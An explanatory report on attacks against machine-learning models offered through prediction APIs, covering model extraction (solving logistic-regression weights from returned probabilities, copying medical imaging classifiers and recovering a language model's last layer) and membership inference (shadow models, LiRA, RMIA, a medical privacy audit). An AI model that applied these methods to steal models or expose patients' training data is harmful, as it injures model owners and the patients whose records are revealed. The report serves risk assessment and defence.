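# Security risks of machine-learning models offered through public APIs in medical diagnosis, facial recognition and other safety-critical uses

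## What a prediction API is and who can attack it

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build one that reads chest X-rays, developers collect images that doctors have diagnosed, called the training data. They then run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the doctors' as often as possible. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and the category it returns is the label. Most classifiers also compute a confidence score for each category, such as 78% for pneumonia.

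Many companies keep the finished model on their own servers and give customers access through an application programming interface (API), which outside software uses to send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Engineers call these outputs predictions even when they concern the present, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, so the interface is called a prediction API. The customer never receives the model's parameters or code, which security researchers call black-box access.

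The owner of such a model often wants to keep it secret, because it may have been expensive to build or trained on medical records. But the owner also wants outsiders to query it, and every answer gives them some information about how it works. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, called this the "tension between model confidentiality and public access" and copied models hosted by Amazon and a smaller company, BigML, using only the models' answers. Researchers had been fooling spam filters since at least 2004, but the 2016 paper made the public query interface itself the object of study. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reported more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

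### One radiograph and one selfie

A clinic takes a frontal chest X-ray and stores it as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, which normally includes the patient's details. Lunit, a South Korean company that sells AI software for radiology, offers its chest X-ray product in two forms. One runs entirely on the clinic's own servers. In the other, a component at the clinic anonymises the data and sends it to Lunit's model on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

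Lunit's published API documentation describes each step of the exchange. The client's software uploads the file with an API key, a string of characters that proves the sender has permission. The server returns a reference number for the image. The software then requests an analysis, which takes just under two seconds in the documentation's sample, and collects the results. The sample results are scores from 0 to 100 for ten findings, including 80.35 for fibrosis (scarring), 77.53 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 0.43 for air in the abdominal cavity. The findings are independent, so the scores need not add up to 100. Any finding above a threshold, 15 by default, counts as present. Further requests return a heat map, outlines of the suspicious areas, and short report sentences that place each finding in a zone of the lung. A radiologist or another doctor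 receives all of this and decides what to do about the patient.

Suppose a bank lets people open an account by phone. The bank's app takes a photo of an identity card and a selfie and sends both to the bank's server, which passes them to another company's face-matching service. *Comparing faces in images* describes one such service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The service finds the face in each image and returns a match score, which AWS calls similarity. It also returns the position of the face, the coordinates of the eyes, nose and mouth, the angle of the head, the sharpness and brightness of the picture, and a separate confidence score that the picture contains a face. By default, the service reports a match only when similarity is at least 80%, but the caller can change that threshold. The bank's server then applies the bank's own rule and sends the app a pass or a refusal.

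The customer holding the phone therefore gets one bit of information, while the bank's developers get all the numbers. But an attacker doesn't need to go through the bank, because anyone with an AWS account can send pairs of faces to the same service, lower the threshold, and see scores for pairs the bank would have refused.

### What a reply can contain

Prediction services differ a good deal in how much they return, and an attacker can record all of it, query after query.

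- The sparsest reply is a bare label. SmartChest, which the US medical-device regulator, the FDA, describes as triage and notification software for chest X-rays, returns a status to the hospital's image archive. According to the device summary that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, a study comes back as "suspected finding", "case processed" or "not processed", along with a count of the images.
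- Confidence scores carry much more. A score between 0 and 100 with two decimal places has about ten thousand possible values, where a yes or no has two. They also change when the input changes slightly, even if the label stays the same.
- A heat map, outline or other explanation adds where in the image the model locates a finding.
- A match score is the similarity a face recognition system reports between two faces.
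- A face template is the list of numbers that a face recognition model computes from a face image and compares with others. Most face-matching services keep it internal. The access-control devices in Control iD's *Facial Template* return it on request, and if a similar face is already enrolled they can also return that person's user number and the match score.
- Free text is the hardest kind of reply to bound in advance. Microsoft's *How to use CXRReportGen Healthcare AI model to generate grounded findings* covers a chest X-ray model that writes its findings as sentences, each with the coordinates of the area concerned. Microsoft offers it for research and not for clinical use.

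### What there is to protect

Computer security sorts harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and NIST applies the same scheme to models under slightly different names. Confidentiality fails when restricted information leaks, either about the model's parameters and design or about its training records. Machine-learning researchers tend to call both kinds of leak "privacy" attacks, which can confuse readers who expect the word to concern only people. Integrity fails when an attacker makes the model work against its purpose and give the answer they want. Availability fails when other users can no longer get timely and reliable answers, for example because an attacker sends inputs that take an unusually large amount of computation.

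Four assets are at stake in the two examples. The model has commercial value, and an attacker can use a copy of it to plan other attacks. The training data may come from patients or photographed people who never dealt with the API's customers. The users' inputs are also sensitive. A request to Microsoft's report-writing model, for example, can include the reason for the examination and the patient's previous report as well as an image. The fourth asset is the decision that follows the model's answer, such as which patient a radiologist looks at first or whether a stranger can open an account in someone else's name.

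That decision determines whether a deployment is safety-critical, meaning that a wrong, late or missing answer can cause serious harm before anybody corrects it. Engineers usually reserve the term for risks of physical injury. But a face match that lets an impostor into a bank account, or points the police to the wrong person, can also do grave damage that is hard to undo, so it makes sense to hold such systems to a similar standard.

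On this definition, the same model can be safety-critical in one use and harmless in another. A face matcher that sorts holiday photos can do little harm. When the result affects someone's rights, privacy or access to services, AWS advises its customers to have a person review it before acting. The risk from a medical model depends just as much on the workflow around it. Radiographs in which SmartChest finds nothing stay in the queue for routine reading, so a patient whose finding is missed loses the chance of an earlier reading. If a hospital used the same output to discharge patients without a doctor reading the image, a miss could do far more harm.

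### The attacker's profile

Whether an attack is realistic depends on who is attempting it. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes privacy attacks in terms of the adversary, motive, target and method. For a prediction API, the main considerations are how many queries the attacker can make, what the API returns, what the attacker already knows and what they want.

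An attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can afford or are allowed to make. Price alone has rarely been much of a barrier. When Tramèr and colleagues surveyed the market, the minimum that a model's owner could charge on Google's service was 50 cents per thousand queries, so a hundred thousand queries could cost as little as $50. Limits on accounts and request rates can matter more, and RAND's *Model Extraction* rates copying a model as relatively easy where such safeguards are missing. But the limits have to be tight to have much effect on some attacks, because recent methods of fooling a classifier through its API typically need fewer than a thousand queries, according to NIST.

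How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what the API returns. NIST separates attacks that use confidence scores from those that use only the final label, and treats the label-only setting as more restrictive. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML services in the 2016 survey all returned high-precision scores by default.

Attackers vary widely in what they know beforehand. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing beyond what the API returns. Many levels of knowledge fall between these two. An attacker may know the model's general design, or may hold data resembling the training data, as a rival hospital would. They may also not know whether or how the service crops, resizes or otherwise converts an image before the model processes it. Tramèr and colleagues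 call a query that passes through such a step indirect. An attacker may also know something about a particular person, and someone who already has a patient's scan can make queries that a stranger cannot.

Tramèr and colleagues listed three reasons to copy a model: to stop paying for queries, to learn about its training data, and to find ways to evade it. Other attackers want to pass as someone else or to change a single diagnosis. The attacker may also be an insider with no criminal history. Song and colleagues give the example of a well-meaning hospital employee who is tempted to look at the records when a celebrity is admitted.

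The parts of the profile tend to move together, as three invented attackers illustrate.

| Attacker | Query budget | Outputs seen | Prior knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster using the bank's app | A few tries, if the bank limits retries | Pass or refusal | Photos of the victim | Open an account in the victim's name |
| Same fraudster with an AWS account | As many as they will pay for | Match scores, landmarks, image quality | Photos of the victim, and perhaps which service the bank uses | Prepare an image that will pass at the bank |
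| Rival company with a clinic's API key | Whatever the clinic's contract allows | Ten scores, heat maps, report sentences | Its own X-rays and imaging expertise | Build a competing product |

A threat model is a written record of these assumptions, covering what is protected, who might attack it, and what access and resources the attacker has. A bank that plans only for the first row of the table overlooks the second, which requires very few resources from the fraudster.

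### Three routes to a model

The first route is through ordinary queries, and it is the one specific to machine learning. The attacker sends valid requests and does the damage by choosing particular inputs or analyzing the answers. This doesn't require any software to malfunction, and a firewall that lets paying customers through won't stop it.

Attackers can also exploit faults in the software around the model, such as the web server, the program that opens image files, or the storage system. They may then be able to take the model file or the patients' images directly, without having to infer anything. In September 2026, intruders gained full control of a university's server running MONAI Label, software for labelling medical scans, through a flaw that required no account, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). NIST leaves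 attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity. That division is reasonable for a taxonomy, but a hospital has to defend both the model and the platform.

Someone who can observe the traffic between the clinic and the server has a third route of attack, even if they never send a query. Encryption hides the content of the messages but usually leaves their size and timing visible, and these can vary with the input or the answer.

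### Public, vetted and accidental access

Internet APIs described as public differ greatly in how many people can query them. AWS's face comparison service is close to fully public, since it requires only an account. Microsoft restricts its comparable service much more. To use face identification or verification on Azure, a customer must register, choose from a set of approved uses and already work directly with a Microsoft account team. Microsoft bars US police departments altogether.

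Vetting customers reduces the number of potential attackers and tells the provider whom to pursue after an attack. It protects less against stolen API keys, because a server that checks only the key cannot distinguish the customer from a thief. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that in March 2026 an attacker found keys belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in an employee's poorly secured app and used $600,000 worth of model access.

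Some servers are open to everyone by mistake. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine, accepts connections only from that machine by default. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* reports that about 175,000 installations were reachable by anyone because their users had changed this setting. Other programs ship with login switched off. The security company Intruder found many services with no login for this reason, including some whose owners clearly believed they were internal (*We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services*, The Hacker News, 2026). *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a separate count of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login at the web level.

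These surveys cover AI servers in general, many of them running chatbots, and give no figure for diagnostic or face recognition models. But they suggest that an obscure address offers little protection. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that AWS runs tens of thousands of decoy systems to watch attackers, and that the median time before a stranger first contacted a new one fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The quickest contact came after 87 seconds. Strangers would therefore probably find a hospital's test server even if it were open to the internet for only an afternoon.

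## Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker tries to rebuild someone else's model from its answers to queries. How closely the copy matches the original depends largely on the type of model. The attacker can calculate every parameter of the simplest types, but can usually only imitate a deep network of the kind used to analyze medical images. The imitation is called a surrogate model.

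### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a simple and very common classifier, in medicine as elsewhere. It describes each case by a list of d numbers, called features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. If x stands for the features and w for the weights, then

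ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

An attacker who sends x and receives p knows everything in this equation except w and b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find all d + 1 unknowns.

Suppose a model has two features, and the attacker sends three inputs.

| Input | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 | b = −2 |
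| (1, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | w₁ + b = −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | w₂ + b = 0.5 |

The solution is b = −2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.5. The attacker can now compute the model's answers without querying the API. For the input (1, 1), the total is 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.8176, the same number the API would return. The queries work if each adds an independent equation. If the attacker had sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), they would have learned nothing about w₂.

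The number of queries needed depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data. Eleven queries would recover a risk score with ten features, even if a hospital had spent years collecting 100,000 records to build it. Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained on public data sets, including one on breast cancer with ten features and one on diabetes with eight. Across all their two-class models, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth.

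### Amazon and BigML in 2016

The same researchers then attacked two commercial services. They trained the target models in their own accounts and used only the access an ordinary customer would have.

Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction for logistic regression. One target sorted handwritten digits into ten classes using 64 features, so it had 650 parameters. The researchers copied it with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. Copying a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. It took more queries because Amazon sorted numerical features into bins before passing them to the model, so the researchers first had to find the bin edges by looking for jumps in the answers. Both copies matched their targets on all tested inputs.

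BigML sold access to decision trees, which have no such equation to solve. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether a loan exceeds a certain amount, and each path ends in a leaf with its own label and confidence score. The researchers used the scores to tell leaves apart, since two inputs that returned the same label and score had probably reached the same leaf. By changing one feature at a time and narrowing down where the result changed, they could reconstruct the tests along each path. The attack took 1,722 queries on a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features and returned a result from partway down the tree. A version of the attack that exploited this needed only 1,150 queries and less than eleven minutes.

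An API can try to prevent this by returning only labels. A label doesn't give the attacker an equation, but it still shows which side of the model's decision boundary an input lies on. In an older method by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, the attacker moves along a line until the label flips, and repeats this until they have enough boundary points to calculate the weights. That took about 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, 50 times as many as with scores. Tramèr and colleagues also tried training a rough copy, querying the target model on the inputs the copy classified with the least confidence, and retraining the copy on the results. With 827 queries on average, this produced copies that matched more than 99% of the targets' labels.

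Small neural networks were harder to copy. When the API returned scores, making a copy that was more than 99.9% faithful took 5,410 queries on average. When it returned only labels, the researchers used 108,200 queries per model to reach about 99%, and they doubted this would save an attacker any money over paying for the service. Withholding scores therefore made copying much more expensive but didn't prevent it. These services and prices are ten years old, but the algebra still applies to any API that returns precise probabilities from a logistic regression.

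### Imitating a deep network

Exact extraction is possible for some neural networks too. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The output of such a network is made up of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease is where one unit switches on. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes an attack that finds the creases and calculates the weights from the change in slope at each one. It worked on real networks with two layers, and later work extended it to deeper ones. But the attacker needs to choose inputs freely and see very precise outputs, which isn't possible with a medical service that resizes every image and rounds its scores.

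To copy larger networks, attackers normally train a surrogate model. They gather unlabelled inputs, send them to the API, and train the surrogate on the inputs and the API's answers. These answers serve as labels that a radiologist would otherwise have to provide. Many refinements aim to get more information from each query, such as choosing inputs on which the surrogate's predictions are uncertain or using the heat maps that some APIs return. An attacker with no relevant data can generate artificial inputs, although this can take millions of queries.

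A copy can be judged by its accuracy or its agreement with the target. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the copy gives the correct diagnosis. Agreement, also called fidelity, is the share in which it gives the same answer as the target, errors included. Suppose the target labels X-rays only as showing pneumonia or not, and labels 90 out of 100 correctly. A copy that gives all the same answers has 90% accuracy and 100% agreement. Another model could also label 90 correctly but make its ten errors on different X-rays, so it would agree with the target on only 80.

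Jagielski and Papernot link these measures to the attacker's motive. Someone who wants to stop paying for an API wants an accurate copy and would be happy for it to correct the target's mistakes. For an attacker preparing another attack, agreement matters more, because they are looking for those mistakes. Training a surrogate can achieve only limited agreement. When the researchers ran the target's training procedure twice with the same design and data, they got two different models, because training involves random starting values, a random order of examples and small variations in how graphics chips do arithmetic.

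Agreement also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, a copy of a small neural network matched its target on 98.17% of ordinary test data but only 94.32% of inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible values. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, recommends reporting agreement at each number of queries, since a final figure may not show whether the explanations saved the attacker ten queries or millions. It does not rank extraction methods across papers because the experiments differ in too many ways at once, and the same caution applies to the medical results below.

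### Copies of medical imaging models

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test on medical images in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*. They assumed an attacker who can make 5,000 queries, sees only a label each time and has no access to the training data. Their main target was RadFormer, which classifies ultrasound images of the gallbladder as normal, benign or malignant. Its developers had trained it on 1,255 images from 218 patients. The researchers replaced those images with proxy data, 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos. They ignored the diagnoses that came with the videos and relied on RadFormer's answers.

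A standard attack trains only on the 5,000 frames that the target has labelled. The researchers' method, QueryWise, also uses the unlabelled frames. It first trains a model called the anchor on the labelled frames, then trains a second model, the copy, on all the frames. For the unlabelled frames, the copy learns from the estimates of both the anchor and a running average of the copy's own earlier versions. QueryWise skips any frame on which the anchor's confidence is below 95%, to limit the damage from wrong estimates.

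The table shows results for two network designs, ResNet-50 and DeiT. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases cleared. The radiologists' results come from earlier research on the same task.

| Reader | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFormer (target) | 90.16% | 92.86% | 90.00% | |
| Radiologist A | 70.00% | 70.70% | 87.30% | |
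| Radiologist B | 68.30% | 73.20% | 81.10% | |
| ResNet-50 copy, standard attack | 71.31% | 71.43% | 87.50% | 68.85% |
| ResNet-50 copy, QueryWise | 72.95% | 81.00% | 79.00% | 80.33% |
| DeiT copy, standard attack | 71.31% | 78.57% | 81.25% | 74.59% |
| DeiT copy, QueryWise | 77.05% | 90.00% | 76.00% | 77.05% |

QueryWise improved both copies. The DeiT copy was more accurate, but the ResNet-50 copy agreed with RadFormer more often. An attacker who wants a working diagnostic model would therefore prefer the DeiT copy, while one who wants to learn how RadFormer behaves would prefer the ResNet-50 copy. Raj and colleagues emphasise that the DeiT copy was more accurate than either radiologist. It found far more of the cancers than they did, but it also raised more false alarms than anything else in the table.

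The attack did worse against the second target, which classified lung ultrasound images as COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or healthy. The target had an accuracy of 89.91%, and a standard copy had 65.97%. QueryWise raised the copy's agreement with the target from 70.59% to 71.22% but lowered its accuracy to 63.87%. The resulting copy recognised 33% of the COVID-19 images, compared with 83% for the target.

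Both targets were research models, so these results don't directly measure how vulnerable any commercial product is. The gallbladder experiment may also overstate how well an attacker would do, because largely the same group of researchers published RadFormer's training images and the videos used to query it. An outside attacker's images might resemble the training data less.

The resemblance between an attacker's queries and the target's own data seems to matter a great deal. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, attacked a model that classifies pathology images, using everyday photographs and a different kind of tissue image as queries. The target's accuracy was 85.72%, the same as that of a model they had deliberately corrupted earlier in the case study. Their table lists the copies' accuracy as 34.69% when the target returned scores and 36.32% when it returned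 only labels, while their text gives 37.06% and 40.15%. Either way, the copies were less than half as accurate as the target. *StolenLoRA* (2025) found a related limit in models specialised with LoRA, a method for adapting a large model to a narrow task with relatively little computing. Even a near-perfect copy behaved like its target mainly on the kind of data the target was built for.

At the other extreme, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) gave the attacker the target's network design and images from the same data set as the target's training images. Copies of a chest X-ray model agreed with the original about 96% of the time. Good data doesn't guarantee success, though. Under the same conditions, copies of a breast ultrasound model agreed with the original only about 81% of the time.

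Baltz and colleagues also tested whether 96% agreement makes a copy interchangeable with the original. They created thousands of slightly different versions of the chest X-ray copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. Agreement with the target stayed near 96% at every setting, and no version differed from the reference copy on more than 4.35% of images, but the images on which they differed varied from version to version. With 1% of units switched off, about 30% of images received a conflicting answer from at least one of 5,000 versions. With 10% switched off, more than 70% did. These figures overstate the doubt about a typical patient, because one dissenting version in 5,000 was enough to count an image, but they show that two copies with the same overall agreement with the target can fail different patients.

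### Language models

Researchers have exactly recovered a small part of the parameters of large language models. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. There may be 100,000 scores, but the model's last layer computes them all from a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in the list. With enough sets of scores, an attacker can work out the length of the list and then recover the last layer, apart from a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the output.

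Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on commercial systems. OpenAI's API returned scores for only the top few tokens, but it also let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the entire last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that recovering the last layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. In a post with the same title (2024), the researchers said that the attack probably could not be extended to a whole model, because the calculation stops working at the first layer that isn't linear.

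Copying a language model's abilities is easier than copying its parameters. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Without the consent of the more capable model's owner, distillation amounts to approximate extraction.

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying US models through their answers on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have used millions of requests to take billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread the requests over pools of premium accounts and used a grey market of intermediaries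 to hide their locations. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the value of the data taken from other models.

The usual reply is that distillation is common. Help Net Security describes it as a standard way to train AI models, and the agencies call it "legitimate and useful" in AI research. The disagreement is therefore more about permission, scale and concealment than about the method. The agencies also maintain that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it.

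In their 2024 post, Carlini's team wrote that most researchers, themselves included, had dismissed extraction as impractical, partly because distilling a model would cost about as much as training one. The US agencies now say that distillation has considerably shortened the accused companies' development times and reduced their costs. A medical model that writes its findings as sentences could be copied the same way, since every report it returns can be used directly as a training example.

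### What a copy is worth

The vendor of a copied model could lose part of its investment. Expert labels are among the most expensive parts of a diagnostic model, and an attacker gets each one for the price of a query. But even the best copy of a gallbladder model was 13 percentage points less accurate than its target. A copy also lacks the clinical studies and regulatory clearance that a hospital would normally expect, so a rival who wants to sell it legally still has most of the work to do.

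A rival who skips those steps puts patients at risk. The rival could market a copy using the original's test results, which would not apply to it. The COVID-19 copy agreed with its target on 71% of images but missed two-thirds of the COVID-19 cases. A copy's errors may also affect different groups of people than the original's do. In experiments on census data, Baltz and colleagues found that versions of a copy that agreed with the original about equally often could differ in how unequally they treated Black and white people.

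None of these medical experiments involved a clone in clinical use, and Raj and colleagues don't report one. Apart from distillation, there is little evidence that extraction has caused real-world harm. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates as a striking example, but gives no evidence that the fraudsters had extracted a model.

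An attacker can also study a surrogate in private, without paying for queries or alerting the provider, and use it to craft inputs that mislead the original. The surrogate can expose training data too. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to extract a face recognition model covering 40 people, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. Doing this by querying the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. The target was a simple model trained on a small public collection of photographs, but the difference in queries shows why an attacker might make a copy first.

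Many attackers don't need a copy of the model. A clinic that needs a few hundred readings a year would use more queries copying the model than it would save. A hospital with thousands of X-rays already labelled by its own radiologists can train a model directly, without inheriting the target's mistakes. A fraudster who wants to open a bank account needs only one image that passes, and can look for it by querying the face-matching service itself. Tramèr and colleagues note that both theory and experiment suggest that evading a model is easier than copying it. Someone who wants to know whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data can likewise start with the API's answers about that scan.

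## Finding out whose data trained a model

Suppose an attacker has a copy of someone's chest X-ray and wants to know whether a hospital used it to train a diagnostic model. They send the image to the model's API and look at the confidence score. If the score is higher than a model trained without that image would normally give, the image may have been in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. The attack can take a single query per patient, so an attacker can pose as an ordinary customer.

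### Why training leaves a trace

Training raises a model's confidence in the correct answer for each record in the training data. Much of the increase comes from learning patterns that hold for other patients too, such as what fluid in a lung looks like. But some of it comes from fitting details unique to one record, so the model is slightly more confident about its training records than about new ones. A model is overfitted when this gap is large.

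The gap between training records and new ones can be large even when the model seems to handle new records well. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The classifiers correctly labelled 99.94% of their training images and 93.63% of new ones. But their average loss, a penalty that grows as confidence in the correct label falls, was 71 times as high on the new images.

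An ordinary X-ray has little effect on the trained model, because thousands of similar images change its parameters in the same way. If a patient has a rare disease or unusual anatomy, the training data may contain nothing else like their X-ray. The model's confidence about that patient can then depend heavily on whether the developers trained it on that X-ray.

### From shadow models to likelihood ratios

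Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, carried out the first attack on machine-learning models that infers whether a record was in the training data. They trained several shadow models, surrogates whose training data they knew, and recorded how these models scored records inside and outside that data. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets of scores apart and applied it to the target model's outputs. Against a neural network trained on records of hospital stays in Texas, the attack classified 83% of records correctly, where guessing would have classified about half correctly. When the network returned only a label, the attack still classified 73% correctly, because the network made different kinds of mistakes on records inside and outside its training data.

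A much simpler attack comes close to this accuracy. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) counted a record as part of the training data if the model's error on it was below a single threshold. This method can misclassify easy records as members. Any competent model gives a textbook case of pneumonia a high score, whether or not the case was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. It was right 60% of the time overall, but of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were.

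The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) tests each record separately to judge whether the target model was trained on it. The attacker trains many shadow models, also called reference models, half of them with the record and half without. They then convert each model's confidence p in the correct label to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it. Finally, they query the target and calculate how much more likely its score is under the first curve than under the second.

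LiRA needs more than a hundred reference models to work well. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) reduced this to one or two with the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), which also compares each record with other people's records. Suppose a reference model gives the correct diagnosis for an X-ray 80% confidence and the target model gives it 96%, a ratio of 1.2. For another patient's X-ray, the figures are 90% and 91.8%, a ratio of only 1.02. The attack repeats this comparison with many other X-rays and counts how often the first X-ray has the higher ratio. If the target model is more confident about everything, the other ratios rise too, so the first X-ray gains no advantage.

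### How an average hides an exposed patient

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. For a single record, the AUC is the chance that a model trained with the record gives it a higher score than a model trained without it. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, then

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

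Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the converted scores from models trained with the record, and μ_out and σ_out are the corresponding values for models trained without it. Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The table works through two invented records, both with standard deviations of 0.7. The percentages are the confidence scores that correspond to the means.

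| | Unusual record | Ordinary record |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score when trained with it | 4.0 (98.2%) | 2.1 (89.1%) |
| Mean score when trained without it | 2.0 (88.1%) | 2.0 (88.1%) |
| Difference divided by √(0.7² + 0.7²) | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.54 |

Suppose the target model returns a score of 3.8 for each record. For the unusual record, that score is about 26 times as likely if the record was in the training data. For the ordinary record, it is only 1.4 times as likely, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

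If one record in a thousand is like the first and the rest are like the second, the average AUC is still 0.54. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the attack barely works, although it would nearly always succeed against the unusual record. Differences of this size occur in practice. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found records that an attack could recognise 99.9% of the time with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At the same false alarm rate, it recognised only 4% of members on average.

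### An audit of seven clinical datasets

Most studies of medical models had reported only average privacy risk. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) measured the risk for individual patients, using seven datasets of real clinical records. Moritz Knolle told Physics World, "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning" (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*).

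| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest findings |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | The same 14 findings |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | Eye diseases |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Benign, malignant or not a growth |
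| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients. Each record was therefore in the training data of 100 models and missing from the other 100, and the researchers used the two sets of scores to calculate its AUC with the formula above. They gave each patient the highest AUC among their records, because recognising one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the data. The patient-level score therefore applies to an attacker who holds that patient's most revealing record. The researchers had first split the data by record instead of by patient, but a model trained without one of a patient's X-rays had then often trained on a very similar one, which made the attack look weaker than it was.

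In every dataset, the attack succeeded almost perfectly against a few patients, although its overall success rate was close to guessing. Careless training doesn't explain this, because the researchers took steps to prevent overfitting and the models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results.

Larger models and more detailed images exposed more people. With the smallest network for skin images, which had about 1.5 million parameters, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more. The share rose to 1 in 10,000 with a larger network of the same type and to 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer, a much larger model. The biggest jump, to 1 in 10, came when the same transformer used images of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64. The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each image as a separate patient. They found a similar trend in the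 much larger CheXpert dataset, though fewer patients were at high risk.

Some groups of patients were more exposed than others. Knolle told the Spanish science news agency SINC, in an interview that laSexta published as *La IA médica puede exponer la privacidad de pacientes con enfermedades raras*, that the team saw no clear pattern among the highest-risk cases until they compared the most vulnerable 1% of records with each dataset as a whole. In the emergency data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared in that 1% more than twice as often as their share of the data predicted. Records of Black patients were 31% more frequent there than expected, and those of cancer patients 18% more frequent.

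The most extreme result came from the mammograms, where images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the whole dataset. The models were trained to predict breast density, without tumour labels, so a model can expose patients because of a feature unrelated to its task. Small groups tended to be over-represented, but the correlation with group size was weak to moderate, so other factors must also play a part.

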